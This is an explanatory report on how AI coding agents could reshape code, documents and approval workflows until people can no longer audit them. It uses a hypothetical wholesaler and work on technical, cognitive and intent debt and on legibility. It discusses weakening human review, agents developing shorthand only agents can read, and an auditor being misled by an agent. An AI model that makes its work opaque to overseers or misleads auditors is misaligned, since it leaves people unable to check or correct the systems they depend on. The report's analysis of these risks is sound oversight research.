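# AI agents that reshape codebases, documents and workflows until humans can no longer audit them

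## What auditing requires and how it can be lost

AI agents are AI models that carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a file editor, a web browser or a terminal. Companies now hand them much of the work of writing and maintaining software, and a growing share of the related documents and office procedures. A person sets the goal and the agent edits real files, but nobody checks every step. Some engineers and AI safety researchers fear that organisations will come to run on systems that people can no longer explain, check or restore to an earlier state. This could happen gradually, even if each change is useful and looks harmless to whoever approves it.

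### An agent in the accounts department

A hypothetical wholesaler sends out 4,000 invoices a month. Its invoicing software calculates each customer's bill, including discounts and tax, and emails it. A manual describes how the accounts staff should handle disputed charges, and an approval procedure requires a manager to sign off any refund above €2,000. An AI agent maintains the software, the manual and the procedure.

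The software's codebase, or repository, contains its files and the history of their changes. Suppose the sales director wants Irish customers to have 30 days to pay instead of 14. Someone in accounts types the request in ordinary English. The agent finds every place in the codebase where the software computes a due date, edits those places, and runs the test suite. These tests are programs that run the software and check that it behaves as expected. One might bill a customer for €100 of goods and check that the total with 23 percent tax is €123. If a test fails, the agent reads the error message, changes the code and tries again. Finally, it rewrites the manual's page on payment terms.

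The result usually goes through review before it is used. The agent opens a pull request, a proposed set of changes that shows the old lines beside the new ones. In code review, a colleague reads the proposal, asks for corrections and eventually approves it. The change then merges into the codebase, and the history records what changed, when, and under whose account. A refund follows a similar path. A clerk drafts it, a program checks the amount, and a manager approves it. Such a sequence of steps through people and software is called a workflow, and an agent can edit the steps as easily as code if they are stored in software settings.

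Real agents handle harder tasks than payment terms. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's account of how it uses its Claude models, describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of jobs on the company's computers. An engineer gave Claude some text about the problem and access to the machines. Claude tried one setting after another, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging option and confirmed a fix in about two hours, instead of the two to three days the work would normally have taken.

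Code review and tests catch different things. A reviewer has to understand a colleague's change, which exposes hidden assumptions and spreads knowledge of the software through the team, as the software engineer Addy Osmani argues (Osmani (2026), in *Comprehension Debt*). Tests don't spread that knowledge, and they cover only behaviour that somebody thought to specify. Osmani gives the example of an item on a screen that turns completely transparent when a user drags it, which nobody thinks to write a test against. When an agent changes how the software behaves and rewrites hundreds of tests to match, all the tests pass, but someone still has to judge whether they should have changed.

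### What "auditable" means

In this report, a system is auditable if an independent person, with the time and money available, can find out what it does, why it does it, and who changed it, well enough to stop or reverse it.

Most of the words in that definition set a condition. An independent person cannot rely only on the explanation given by the agent or by the employee who asked for the change. To learn why a change was made, the auditor needs a record of intentions. The code shows that Irish customers get 30 days, but not that the sales director promised them that. Because the definition limits time and money, auditability also depends on the budget. If the number of changes grows tenfold and the auditor still has two weeks, the audit may fail even though no single line has become harder to read. The auditor must know enough to predict what else will break if the company goes back to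 last year's discount rules, but she need not explain everything.

People easily confuse auditability with correct behaviour. Suppose that over two years the agent replaces several hundred discount rules with one large table, which it regenerates every night from contracts and old emails. The invoices are right and complaints fall. Then an outside auditor asks why one hotel chain gets 7 percent off. The table lists the discount but not the reason for it. Last month's table no longer exists, and the change history shows only that the agent, working under a shared account, "consolidated pricing logic". Finding the reason would take months, so the software is unauditable even though it works well. If software instead charged the wrong rate of tax in plain, documented code, an auditor might find the mistake in an afternoon.

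Comprehension, the understanding that lets a person explain a system and predict the effect of a change to it, is also different from auditability. The engineer who built the invoicing software may understand it fully, but if she wrote nothing down, an auditor can only take her word for how it works, and the company loses even that when she leaves.

An audit can also succeed when nobody knows all of the code. Suppose a company's software has grown to 200,000 lines, more than anyone there will ever read. But every pricing rule is listed in a specification, a separate document that states what the system is supposed to do. Every change is recorded with the name of the person who approved it, and the software can replay any past invoice step by step. An auditor can then take a sample of invoices, work out the totals from the contracts, trace each discrepancy to a rule and the person who approved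 it, and restore an earlier version on a spare machine to check that it still runs.

Control over a system requires both knowledge of how it works and the authority to change it. The finance director can switch off the invoicing software without understanding it, but without an audit she cannot tell whether this will also stop the tax returns that the agent connected to it last spring. The auditor may have a full account of what is wrong but no authority to fix it.

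### Five links from delegation to dependence

The claim that agents could leave people unable to audit the systems they depend on has five links:

1. People delegate work on a system to agents.
2. The agents restructure the environment they work in, including code, documents and approval steps.
3. Understanding that environment then costs people more than it did before.
4. Checks weaken, because reviewers skim, look at fewer changes or leave the reading to another agent.
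5. The organisation comes to rely on the result so heavily that a return to something people can check costs too much.

At the wholesaler, the accounts department might start by giving the agent routine requests. The agent then merges the discount rules into its nightly table. A colleague who used to review a change in twenty minutes now needs two hours, so he begins to approve whatever passes the tests. By the time somebody objects, the clerks who knew how to bill by hand have left.

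Each link can fail on its own. Delegation, for example, may stay partial. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do and Claude made most of those about how to do it. This is somewhat reassuring about goals but less so about structure, because decisions about how to do a task determine whether a stranger can later follow the code.

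Agents may also leave the structure of a system alone, or tidy it. In April 2026 Claude shipped over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand, work that the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. Such fixes need not make code harder to read. Anthropic reports that many of its staff thought Claude's code was harder to understand and build on than human code in late 2025 and roughly equal by the middle of 2026, though they did not all agree. These employees were judging their own company's product, and they judged code as it arrived, not the state of a codebase after years of such changes. Over time, changes can build up what engineers call technical debt, the future work that shortcuts and poor structure create, and cognitive debt, the shared understanding that a team has lost or never built.

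Even where understanding takes more effort, people may keep making that effort. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026) used records of 300 million work events at 718 firms, along with differences in when those firms adopted AI coding tools. Once firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Coding became more productive, but the gains did not fully carry through to the software that firms produced. Longer queues could explain the longer reviews, but they are a weaker explanation for the additional comments and revisions, which suggest that on average these reviewers had not started approving changes without proper scrutiny. Slower reviews give managers a reason to want lighter ones, so the pressure that review withstood at these firms may grow.

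A company can rely on AI agents and still be able to go back if it keeps an old version of its software in working order and has its clerks bill by hand for one day each quarter. It will also know in advance what going back would take.

An argument that needs five conditions to hold is weaker than any one of them, but these five are not independent. Volume alone can weaken checks, even if agents restructure nothing. Osmani observes that a junior engineer with AI tools can now generate code faster than a senior engineer can critically audit it, whereas seniors used to read code faster than juniors could write it. Human review also became a bottleneck at Anthropic as the amount of code grew. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change there before it merges, and by the company's own retrospective analysis it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents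 on claude.ai. The reviewer is useful for catching defects, but a person who relies on it learns little about what changed. If all five conditions held in enough organisations at once, the result could be gradual disempowerment, a lasting loss of human influence through many small handovers to AI.

### How far delegation has gone

The evidence for delegation itself is strong, at least among AI developers. Before Claude Code appeared in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code Anthropic merged. By May 2026 its share was over 80 percent. When the company filed to go public in October 2026, the French trade publication LeMagIT put the figure at 90 percent in its headline (*90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude*, 2026). Claude wrote over 90 percent of contributions to the codebase in September, and the average engineer contributed over 45 times as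 much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024, according to a report on the amended filing by the Chinese financial news site 金融界 (*Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写*, 2026).

The share is much lower for AI research and development (R&D) as a whole. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI R&D in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic published the estimate in September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and Campbell (2026) reported it the same day in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

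Google offers the nearest comparison. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75 percent of the company's new code, up from 50 percent the previous autumn and 25 percent in 2024, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). Google's engineers approve this code. Nobody has measured the share for the industry as a whole, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). The closest estimate comes from a survey by Sonar, a company that sells tools for checking code. The 1,149 developers and managers surveyed estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42 percent of the code they contributed in 2025. The total volume of code changes has also grown. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, received about one billion commits, or saved sets of changes, in all of 2025,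 and by mid-2026 it was receiving 275 million a week.

These numbers measure quantity, but not always the same quantity. Anthropic's 80 percent is a share of lines merged into production software, while its leaders' earlier public estimates of 90 percent or more also included scripts and experimental code. A rise from 80 to 90 percent could therefore reflect a change in which code is counted as well as more delegation. The company also reported that a typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and said this almost certainly overstated the real gain in productivity. If the 45-fold figure for the following quarter counts the same thing, output per engineer rose more than fivefold in three months. An October 2025 post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, included the guess that engineers whose code was 90 percent AI-written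 would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value.

The share of code written by AI doesn't show who read the code or understood it. Engineers approve Google's AI-generated code, but they may study it for an hour or only glance at it first, and Osmani thinks organisations can no longer assume that reviewed code has been understood. A codebase written almost entirely by agents could be auditable if the records are good, while at the wholesaler a single table was enough to stop the auditor.

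Outsiders also cannot easily check the figures. Anthropic used ratings from its own models to arrive at the 26 percent. Public evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies", according to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. In October 2026, METR, an outside organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, got unusual access to examine how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the evaluators' main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from helping rival developers. METR could disclose that the redactions existed and which conclusions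 rested on the redacted evidence, but readers cannot retrace the reasoning that depends on it. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams.

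## Technical debt and the loss of shared understanding

Long before AI agents, programmers noticed that software can keep working while the people in charge of it lose the ability to change it. Some blamed the state of the code, and others blamed the loss of programmers' knowledge about it. The difference matters once an agent does the work, because an agent can tidy the code while leaving people with less understanding of it.

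### Debt and complexity in code

The comparison with debt comes from *The WyCash Portfolio Management System* (Cunningham, 1992), a short report on software for managing short-term investments. Cunningham's team released early versions quickly and rewrote the mature parts many times. He likened shipping first-time code to borrowing, which speeds up development as long as the team soon repays the debt with a rewrite. Until then, time spent working on code that isn't quite right counts as interest. He did not use the word "principal", but it would be the postponed rewrite. Suppose a programmer at the wholesaler copies the tax calculation into three places to meet a deadline. The principal is the two days she would need to merge the copies, and the interest is the extra hour she spends on every later change in tax rates.

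Ward Cunningham warned that code can work fine and satisfy customers, but that too much of it can still make a program "unmasterable", with each programmer specialising in one part. In *Ward Explains Debt Metaphor*, a 2009 video, he said that by debt he meant the gap between the program and what the team had since learned about the problem, and he rejected the idea that it came from writing bad code on purpose. A team that keeps adding features without reorganising the program around that knowledge eventually makes no progress. The metaphor was therefore about understanding from the start, even if many programmers came to use it for messy code.

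Lehman, in *Laws of Software Evolution Revisited*, treated growing disorder as normal. He had begun studying IBM's programming projects in 1968 and eventually formulated eight laws for software that does a job in the real world. Under the second law, a program becomes more complex as people change it, unless somebody works to prevent this. Each change builds on earlier ones, and the parts come to depend on one another in ways nobody planned. Tidying takes time away from new features, but growth also slows if nobody tidies. Under the fifth law, successive releases contain roughly the same amount of change, because the people involved can absorb only so much at once.

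The evidence for these laws is mixed. Herraiz, Rodriguez and colleagues (2013), in *The Evolution of the Laws of Software Evolution*, reviewed four decades of research and found solid support for the claims that software in use keeps changing and keeps growing. But only one of the nine open-source studies they listed fully upheld the second law, and it was a qualitative review of eight projects. Support for the fifth law was little better. Many of the studies measured only size and counted accelerating growth as evidence against the laws, but size is a poor guide to how well anyone understood the code. The second law also makes an exception for projects that work to contain complexity, so a tidy project doesn't necessarily contradict it. Growing complexity looks more like a consequence of neglect than a law of nature, and agents that tidy code easily could well prevent it. But they could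 also produce far more change than people can absorb, in which case tidier code would not help much.

### Programs as theories

In *Programming as Theory Building*, Naur (1985) argued that the main product of programming is a theory in the programmers' heads, and that the code and its documentation are secondary. He took the word "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, for whom someone who has a theory can do a thing well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer who has the theory of a program knows which part of the world each piece of code deals with, and why each piece is the way it is. When somebody requests a change, she sees how it resembles what the program already does, and so where it belongs.

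His main evidence concerns a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. Group A had written the compiler, and group B wanted to adapt it to a slightly larger programming language and a different computer. Group B received the annotated code, long written discussions of the design, and personal advice. When group A reviewed group B's plans, several major ones did not use facilities that the documentation discussed at length, and relied on patches that would have ruined the compiler's structure. Group A saw this instantly and proposed simple solutions. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without any such advice. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it useless.

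Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up. The program may keep running and producing useful results. Its death becomes visible only when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. He called it "strictly impossible" to rebuild the theory from documentation alone, and thought a new team would usually do better to discard the code and solve the problem from scratch.

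The compiler story shows that a capable and motivated team can have a full written record and still misjudge where a change belongs. It doesn't prove anything stronger, because it is one of two cases that Naur knew at first hand or heard about from those involved, and he did not look for teams that had managed with documentation alone. It is also unclear whether group B overlooked the relevant passages or read them and failed to see that they applied.

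### Debt between systems

Even programmers who fully understand their own program may not know what else depends on it. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) warned that software that learns from data is quick to build but expensive to maintain, partly because much of its technical debt lies outside the code. The paper summed up one reason as "Changing Anything Changes Everything", meaning that if one input to a trained model shifts, the importance of all the other inputs may shift too.

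Another reason is what Sculley and colleagues call undeclared consumers. These are other systems that use a model's output without its maintainers knowing, so even an improvement to the model can break them. Two systems can also influence each other through their effects on the world. If one program chooses the products on a web page and another chooses the reviews, each changes the clicks that the other learns from. An engineer could read every line of either program without finding the connection.

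The paper, whose authors all worked at Google, gives examples but does not count how often such things happen. It is about trained prediction models, though it notes that ordinary software has undeclared consumers too. At the wholesaler, a sales forecast might start using the agent's nightly discount table because somebody in marketing asked for it. An agent that connects systems on request can create many individually sensible dependencies like this in a month.

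### Storey's three debts

Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, drew on both the debt metaphor and the idea of programs as theories. A software engineering researcher at the University of Victoria in Canada, she distinguishes three debts:

| Debt | Where it sits | How it builds up | What it makes harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | In the code | People take shortcuts or leave poor structure in place | Changing the system |
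| Cognitive | In people | A team loses shared understanding faster than it renews it, or never builds it | Predicting what a change will do |
| Intent | In missing or outdated documents, specifications and tests | Nobody records goals, constraints and reasons, or keeps the record current | Telling whether the system still does what it is for |

Cognitive debt is a property of a team. No single person needs to understand the whole of a large system, but the members together need to understand enough to change it safely. Someone who writes code from scratch, even messy code, has to think about what it should do and forms at least a partial picture of it. Someone who accepts the same code from an AI model can skip that effort. Storey links this to cognitive surrender, the researchers Shaw and Nave's term for habitually adopting AI output with minimal scrutiny. Shaw and Nave found that it raises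 people's confidence even when the AI is wrong, which may be why teams don't notice the debt.

The debts make one another worse. Newcomers cannot form an accurate picture of a system if nobody wrote down its purpose, and people who don't understand a system make poor changes to it. Some debts can also be left longer than others. A team can clean up bad code years later, but the reason for a decision may be lost permanently if nobody recorded it.

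Code can be clean and well tested even when the team has high cognitive debt, because cognitive debt depends on how well people understand the code rather than how well it is structured. An agent can remove duplicated code and add hundreds of tests overnight without anyone on the team learning anything from it. Storey therefore thinks that AI may reduce technical debt while making the other two kinds of debt grow faster.

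Storey's main example is a team of students in an entrepreneurship course. By week eight they could no longer make simple changes without breaking something unexpected, and they blamed messy code. When she talked it through with them, nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to fit together. This is an anecdote about one team, and Storey interpreted it while developing the concept it illustrates. Her first account, a blog post, attributed the trouble to cognitive debt, and the later paper added intent debt. She conceded both times that the code might also have been messy. She did not report how much of it AI had written, and a hurried team could have the same trouble without any AI.

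Some readers of the post, including Michael Würsch, objected that cognitive debt is just poor engineering discipline, and that clear specifications, careful reviews and good documentation ought to prevent it. Storey agreed in principle, but replied that AI makes new structure so easy to create that a system can change before a team has formed a stable understanding of it. Würsch may well be right about the remedy, but it takes time, and a company that bought agents to save time will be tempted to skip it.

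### A tidier module for payment reminders

One module of the wholesaler's invoicing software sends reminders to customers who have not paid. Two programmers wrote its 1,900 lines over nine years, and the same date calculation appears in four places. An odd rule gives ten extra days before the first reminder to customers whose numbers start with 7. One of the programmers left the comment "hospitals, promised in 2019 contract" beside it.

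Someone asks the agent to clean up the module. It replaces the 1,900 lines with 600 lines and a settings table, and raises the number of tests from 30 to 200, without changing the module's behaviour. All the tests pass, and a colleague approves the pull request.

Technical debt has fallen, because a new reminder interval now requires one edit instead of four, while cognitive debt has risen. The two programmers could predict what a change to the old module would do, but that code no longer exists, and neither of them has studied its replacement. Intent debt has risen too. The settings table still lists the ten days as "grace period, series 7", but the comment disappeared with the old code. It remains in the change history, where nobody will look unless they suspect it exists.

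A year later the finance director wants to abolish all grace periods. When a programmer removes the ten-day grace period, a test fails. The failure shows that the behaviour changed, which everybody wanted, but not that the company is about to break a contract, so the programmer updates the test.

Small changes in these events would have affected each debt differently. If the agent had copied the comment into a record of decisions, intent debt would not have risen, but the programmers would still have had to learn the new module. Going through it together for an hour might have removed most of the cognitive debt. If both programmers had left the company before the rewrite, there would have been little understanding to lose, and their successors would have had 600 lines to learn instead of 1,900.

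### Whether an agent or a document can hold the theory

Naur's account is hard to apply to an agent that rereads the repository at the start of every session. In *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents*, Burke (2026) argues that working with a model does not change the model, and that whatever it seems to remember is text the software feeds back to it. On a strict reading of Naur, the model therefore cannot learn the theory, and the programmer has to hold it.

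That is a good argument about what lasts between sessions, but an agent might still have a theory while it works. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) offers some evidence that it has part of one. The researchers applied linear probes, simple statistical tools for reading information from a model's internal state, to agents that were editing code. The probes recovered properties of the current program and of later versions the agents had not yet written. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the agent could use it to justify a choice. The recovered properties are also only those of programs. A theory in Naur's sense includes the world the program serves, and an agent could represent the reminder module perfectly while knowing nothing about the hospitals.

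Naur's reason for thinking that only people could hold a theory has weakened since 1985. He argued that programmers must recognise similarities between situations, and that these similarities, like those between faces or tunes, cannot be reduced to rules. But today's AI models learn from examples, and they recognise faces without anyone having written down the criteria. In his second case, programmers who had worked for years on a monitoring system of about 200,000 lines easily solved problems that defeated other groups with full documentation. Claude did similar work on Anthropic's crashing jobs without any such history. This is one success, reported by the company that sells the model, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that diagnosis requires years of close contact.

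Agents are less reliable at explaining why the code is as it is, because they have only the written record and their own inferences. Every session resembles what Naur called revival, in which a new team rebuilds a theory from the text. He warned that a revived theory may differ from the original and clash with the code. In one session an agent might infer that the ten extra days allow for slow bank transfers, and in the next that they are left over from an old discount scheme, and either guess could shape the next change.

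Better records would reduce the guessing. Burke points to a rival tradition, the computer scientist Donald Knuth's literate programming, which holds that well-written prose can convey the theory, so the programmer writes code and an explanatory essay together. Burke built a programming environment on this principle for people and agents, but left experiments with it to future work. Monperrus (2026), in *Knowledge as Code*, argues that code itself can hold knowledge outside anybody's mind and that, unlike prose, it can be checked by running it. In one of his examples, software for a radiotherapy machine stores the machine's measured output, and a test repeats the measurement and fails if the output has drifted. Naur and Monperrus both appeal to the philosopher Karl Popper's idea of knowledge that exists apart from any knower, but they reach opposite conclusions about where a program's knowledge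 can be.

Running the code can show that a machine's output has drifted, but it cannot reveal a promise made to a hospital in 2019. Someone has to record the promise, preferably on the day it is made. A written rationale can then substitute for the part of the theory that consists of reasons. It is less clear that it also enables a reader to make good changes, given what happened to group B. An agent can reread all the documentation before every change, which should help if group B overlooked passages, but helps less if group B read them and missed their relevance.

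An audit requires less understanding than a redesign. An auditor who finds a record of the promise to the hospitals can check it against the contract and restore the rule, even if she could not extend the module elegantly. A system can therefore stay auditable even if Naur was right that no document carries the whole theory. But the record has to be true, which is harder to guarantee if the agent wrote it after the fact. Storey warns that AI-generated documentation can give a team the appearance of understanding and make cognitive debt harder to detect.

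### When ignorance is leverage

Haldar, in *Cognitive Debt and the Future of Programming*, objects that calling something "debt" presumes it is bad. People take out mortgages to buy houses decades before they could pay cash, and a startup may be right to accept messy code while it finds out what customers want. In finance this is called leverage, and it magnifies losses as well as gains. Programming has also advanced by letting people forget details. Hardly anyone inspects the machine instructions that a compiler produces, and nobody understands an entire system down to the physics of the chips. Haldar thinks a programmer needs to understand the right layer in enough detail for the decision at hand. Storey reports a related argument from practitioners, that managers have always had to trust team members without following their work in detail.

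Programmers can safely ignore the machine code that a compiler produces, but compilers have advantages that agents often lack. The programmer keeps the source code and can regenerate the machine code at any time. The programming language has a defined meaning, so others can check whether the compiler translates correctly, and the people who maintain the compiler understand it. Haldar concedes that in most cases a company cannot yet throw away an agent's code, keep the specification and regenerate the program with confidence, though he thinks this is already possible for some kinds of application. He also doubts that people are good at supervising automation that is almost reliable.

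A manager can ask an employee a month later why he did something, but a later session of an agent has only what the earlier session left in the files. The comparison between agent and employee is therefore only as good as those files.

The leverage argument holds for a component if people can state what it should do, check its results without reading the code, and replace it easily when it fails. The code that lays out the wholesaler's invoices as PDF files meets all three conditions. Any clerk can see whether a page looks right, and the agent can quickly write a new version. The reminder module fails the first condition as long as its exceptions reflect promises that nobody has listed. The argument can also fail for a well-specified component that has undeclared consumers, because a replacement that meets the specification may still break a system that relied on behavior the specification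 doesn't cover.

A team also needs to know how much cognitive debt it has, but it gets no regular report of the amount, and a team that overestimates its own understanding will take on too much. Storey regards unexpected results from a programmer's change as a reliable sign of the debt. The wholesaler could check for that sign by having a programmer write down what a small change to the reminder module will do, make the change on a spare copy, and compare the result with her prediction.

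## Legibility: what state simplification teaches about who can read a system

When the wholesaler's agent tidied the payment reminders, it made the code easier to edit, but it also made a promise to some hospitals harder to find. *Seeing Like a State* (1998), by the political scientist and anthropologist James C. Scott, describes similar trade-offs at the scale of whole countries. Scott argued that governments reorganised forests, farms, names and cities so that officials could read them, and that this often destroyed things the people living there relied on. He called the goal legibility. The term means how easily a given observer can read and act on a system, so the legibility of a city or a codebase depends on whether the observer is, for example, a resident, a tax inspector, a programmer or an AI agent.

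### Forests, land, names and cities

Peasants in eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony used the forest for grazing, food, firewood and medicine. Officials cared mainly about the annual revenue from its timber, which forest scientists learned to calculate between about 1765 and 1800. Johann Gottlieb Beckmann's assistants walked through a sample plot with a known number of nails in five colours, one for each size of tree. They marked every tree with a nail of the matching colour, then used the number of nails left over to work out how many trees of each size the plot held. Mathematicians calculated how much wood a standard tree of each size contained. A forester could use the resulting tables to estimate the yield of a whole forest from his office.

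The foresters then changed the forest to fit the tables. They cleared the underbrush and planted trees of the same age in straight rows, often using only Norway spruce. Unskilled crews could now do the work by following a few rules, and the first crop, which could take eighty years to mature, was very profitable. The peasants lost their grazing and medicines right away, but the foresters' trouble began only with the second crop. Clearing the undergrowth and dead wood had driven out animals and insects that helped to renew the soil, and the first spruces had grown in soil the old forest had enriched. Over two or three generations of pure spruce, production fell by 20 to 30 percent. Foresters eventually hung nest boxes and raised ant colonies, which local schoolchildren tended, to replace what earlier foresters had removed.

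Scott found the same sequence elsewhere. Officials cannot read a local practice, so they record a simplified version with only what they need. They then use law, money or force to remake the place to fit the record.

Villagers knew who held the meadow by the river without a map. A cadastral map serves outsiders by showing officials the boundaries and owner of each plot so that they can tax it. It leaves out the soil, the crops and any customary rights to use the land. Once the law recognised only registered owners, those rights could disappear, and millions of cultivators and labourers in British India lost access to land this way. In French-ruled Vietnam, some of the clerks who understood the new paperwork became landlords of whole villages.

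Permanent surnames also served outsiders, since neighbours could tell one another apart without them. In 1849 the Spanish governor of the Philippines ordered everyone to take a surname from an official catalogue. Each town received a few pages of the alphabetical list, so whole towns had surnames starting with the same letter. Priests and officials could no longer accept documents that used any other name. But the new registers rarely recorded people's old names, which made it very hard to trace property and tax payments back to before the change. The wholesaler's auditor has the same difficulty with a discount table that is replaced every night.

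Scott judges a city's legibility by whether a stranger needs a local guide. The winding alleys of medieval Bruges were clear to residents but confusing to outsiders. In Chicago, a new policeman could find any address on the street grid. Baron Haussmann, who rebuilt Paris between 1853 and 1869, cut wide boulevards through the old city partly so that troops could reach rebellious districts quickly.

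### Metis and the four conditions for disaster

Scott uses the Greek word metis for practical knowledge that people gain by doing something in a particular place. A harbour pilot has it, which is why the captain of a large ship hands over control near port. According to legend, Native Americans told European settlers to plant maize when the oak leaves were the size of a squirrel's ear. Unlike a date in an almanac, that rule adjusts for a late spring or a cold hillside. Naur thought that a programmer who has the theory of a program can also explain it, but metis is often hard to explain. One doctor told Scott that he could usually see at a glance whether an infant was seriously ill, though he could not name the exact sign.

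Formal procedures depend on this knowledge but don't contain it. Workers at the equipment manufacturer Caterpillar protested by following the engineers' procedures to the letter, knowing that this would slow the work and lower its quality. The wholesaler's manual requires a reminder on day 15. A good clerk holds one back because she knows the customer's only bookkeeper is on leave, which nobody has written down.

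Scott did not think that all such knowledge deserved saving. Guilds kept their skills secret to protect a monopoly, and few people missed darning socks once machine-made ones were cheap. Nor did he think that simplification alone led to catastrophe. The worst cases, such as Soviet collectivisation and the forced resettlement of Tanzanian farmers into villages, required four conditions together:

1. Officials simplify and reorder nature and society.
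2. They hold what Scott called a high-modernist ideology, an uncritical confidence that experts can redesign society scientifically.
3. An authoritarian state is willing and able to force the design on people.
4. Civil society is too weak to resist.

### Who reads the agent's work

In Scott's cases, officials were the readers, and the villagers whose lives they simplified lost the use of what they knew. At the wholesaler, the reader may be the agent, a finance director who looks only at monthly totals, or a new programmer. The agent simplifies customers' individual agreements into rows in a table and clerks' judgement into a fixed approval step. The practical knowledge at risk belongs to the clerks and the older programmers. The company also depends on that knowledge, so it can harm itself by ignoring it, unlike a prince who ignored the peasants' medicinal bark.

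Auditing depends most on whether agents make work more uniform, and so easier for everyone to read, or make it readable mainly to agents.

Uniformity can help even local people. In *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010), Scott describes a road between Durham and Guilford in Connecticut that people in Durham call the Guilford Road and people in Guilford call the Durham Road. Both names are useful, but several nearby towns also have a Durham Road, so an ambulance dispatcher sending help to a crash needs the official name, Route 77. In a reply, *Promiscuous, Productive Ideas* (Cato Unbound, 2010), the economist Donald Boudreaux accepted that standard names lose local knowledge but stressed that they let many more people coordinate. An agent that moves four copies of a date calculation into one place similarly helps every later reader.

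Some evidence suggests that agents benefit from the same tidiness as people. Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, built six pairs of codebases. The two versions in each pair behaved identically, but one had many more of the faults that an automatic code checker flags, such as duplicated logic and dead code. Claude Code attempted 33 tasks ten times on each version, without being told which version it had. It succeeded equally often on both, but on the cleaner versions it used 7 to 8 percent fewer tokens (the units of text a model processes) and went back to files it had already edited 34 percent less often.

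Companies that pay for tokens therefore have a small reason to keep code tidy. The equal success rate is a concern, because if an agent copes just as well with messy code, no one can tell from its results that people can no longer follow the code. The experiment used one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and did not test human readers. Trivedi and Schmitt also work for SonarSource, which makes the checker that was used to define "clean". Agents seldom mention readability as a goal. *Do AI Agents Really Improve Code Readability?* (2026) searched the messages that agents attach to their changes and found terms related to readability in 0.3 percent of them, though agents may improve readability without saying so.

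Agents could also develop ways of working that suit only themselves. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns of "legibility collapse", drawing on an argument by Schroeder de Witt and colleagues. Agents that work together may come to use compressed signals, shared conventions and role-specific shorthand, which make coordination efficient and, for the same reason, are harder for people to read. This expectation is based on reasoning, not measurement. People can also deliberately design a system for agents to read, as OpenAI did when it organised an agent-built repository primarily for its agents.

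The officials in James C. Scott's *Seeing Like a State* simplified local customs into a short list of categories because they could not keep ten thousand of them in their heads. An agent can search ten thousand special cases in minutes, so it may have no need to reduce them. Its codebase might then come to resemble the old streets of Bruges, another of Scott's examples, and make sense only to the agent that uses it every day.

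### From bureaucrats to algorithms

Farrell and Fourcade (2023), in *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*, noticed this difference in machine learning systems, which sort people by patterns in data. Algorithms keep more detail than the crude, broad categories of nineteenth-century bureaucracies and can put people into much narrower groups, but these groups are often hard for people to understand. Netflix, for example, sorts its viewers into more than two thousand "microcommunities".

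Farrell and Fourcade worry most that this makes it harder for people to object. American lenders once refused credit to whole neighbourhoods, most of them poor and Black. The practice was unjust, but anyone could see it on a map and campaign against it. A modern lender's algorithm might use the average battery level of an applicant's phone as one of many weak signals. Rejected applicants may never learn what they have in common, and even specialists may struggle to explain the result. Janeway (2023), in *High-Tech Modernism*, replied that the idea seems designed for advanced and more or less liberal economies, and should also cover the limits of machine learning and the management of work.

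Under the wholesaler's old price list, a hotel could complain that it belonged in the "large customer" group. If the agent computes a separate discount for each customer every night, the hotel has no group to compare itself with, and the clerk who answers the phone has no rule to quote.

At that point the company is like Scott's officials, looking from outside at a place it cannot read. *How to Count AIs* (2026) applies Scott in the same way, arguing that agents are invisible to the state because the state does not know how to tell one from another. It proposes legal entities called A-corps that would connect agents to identifiable people. Scott warned that an outsider who depends on a local guide can be manipulated by that guide. An auditor who can read the invoicing software only by asking the agent can also be misled, even if the agent's mistakes are unintentional.

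### Where the comparison is weak

Scott's planners had a design for society and the power to impose it. The wholesaler's agent changes the payment terms because someone in accounts asked it to, not because it has a design of its own for the business, and a manager can take away its access.

Simplification can do harm without a grand design, however. From the 1790s until 1917, France taxed houses by their doors and windows, because an assessor could count these without going inside. Peasants responded by building houses with as few openings as possible, which damaged their health for generations, though nobody had planned this. Thousands of small edits could reshape a codebase in a similar way if each one has to pass the same tests. Clerks have to use the software their employer provides, so the company has the power to impose each change on them as soon as it is merged. Scott thought that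 factories and private bureaucracies often work like small states.

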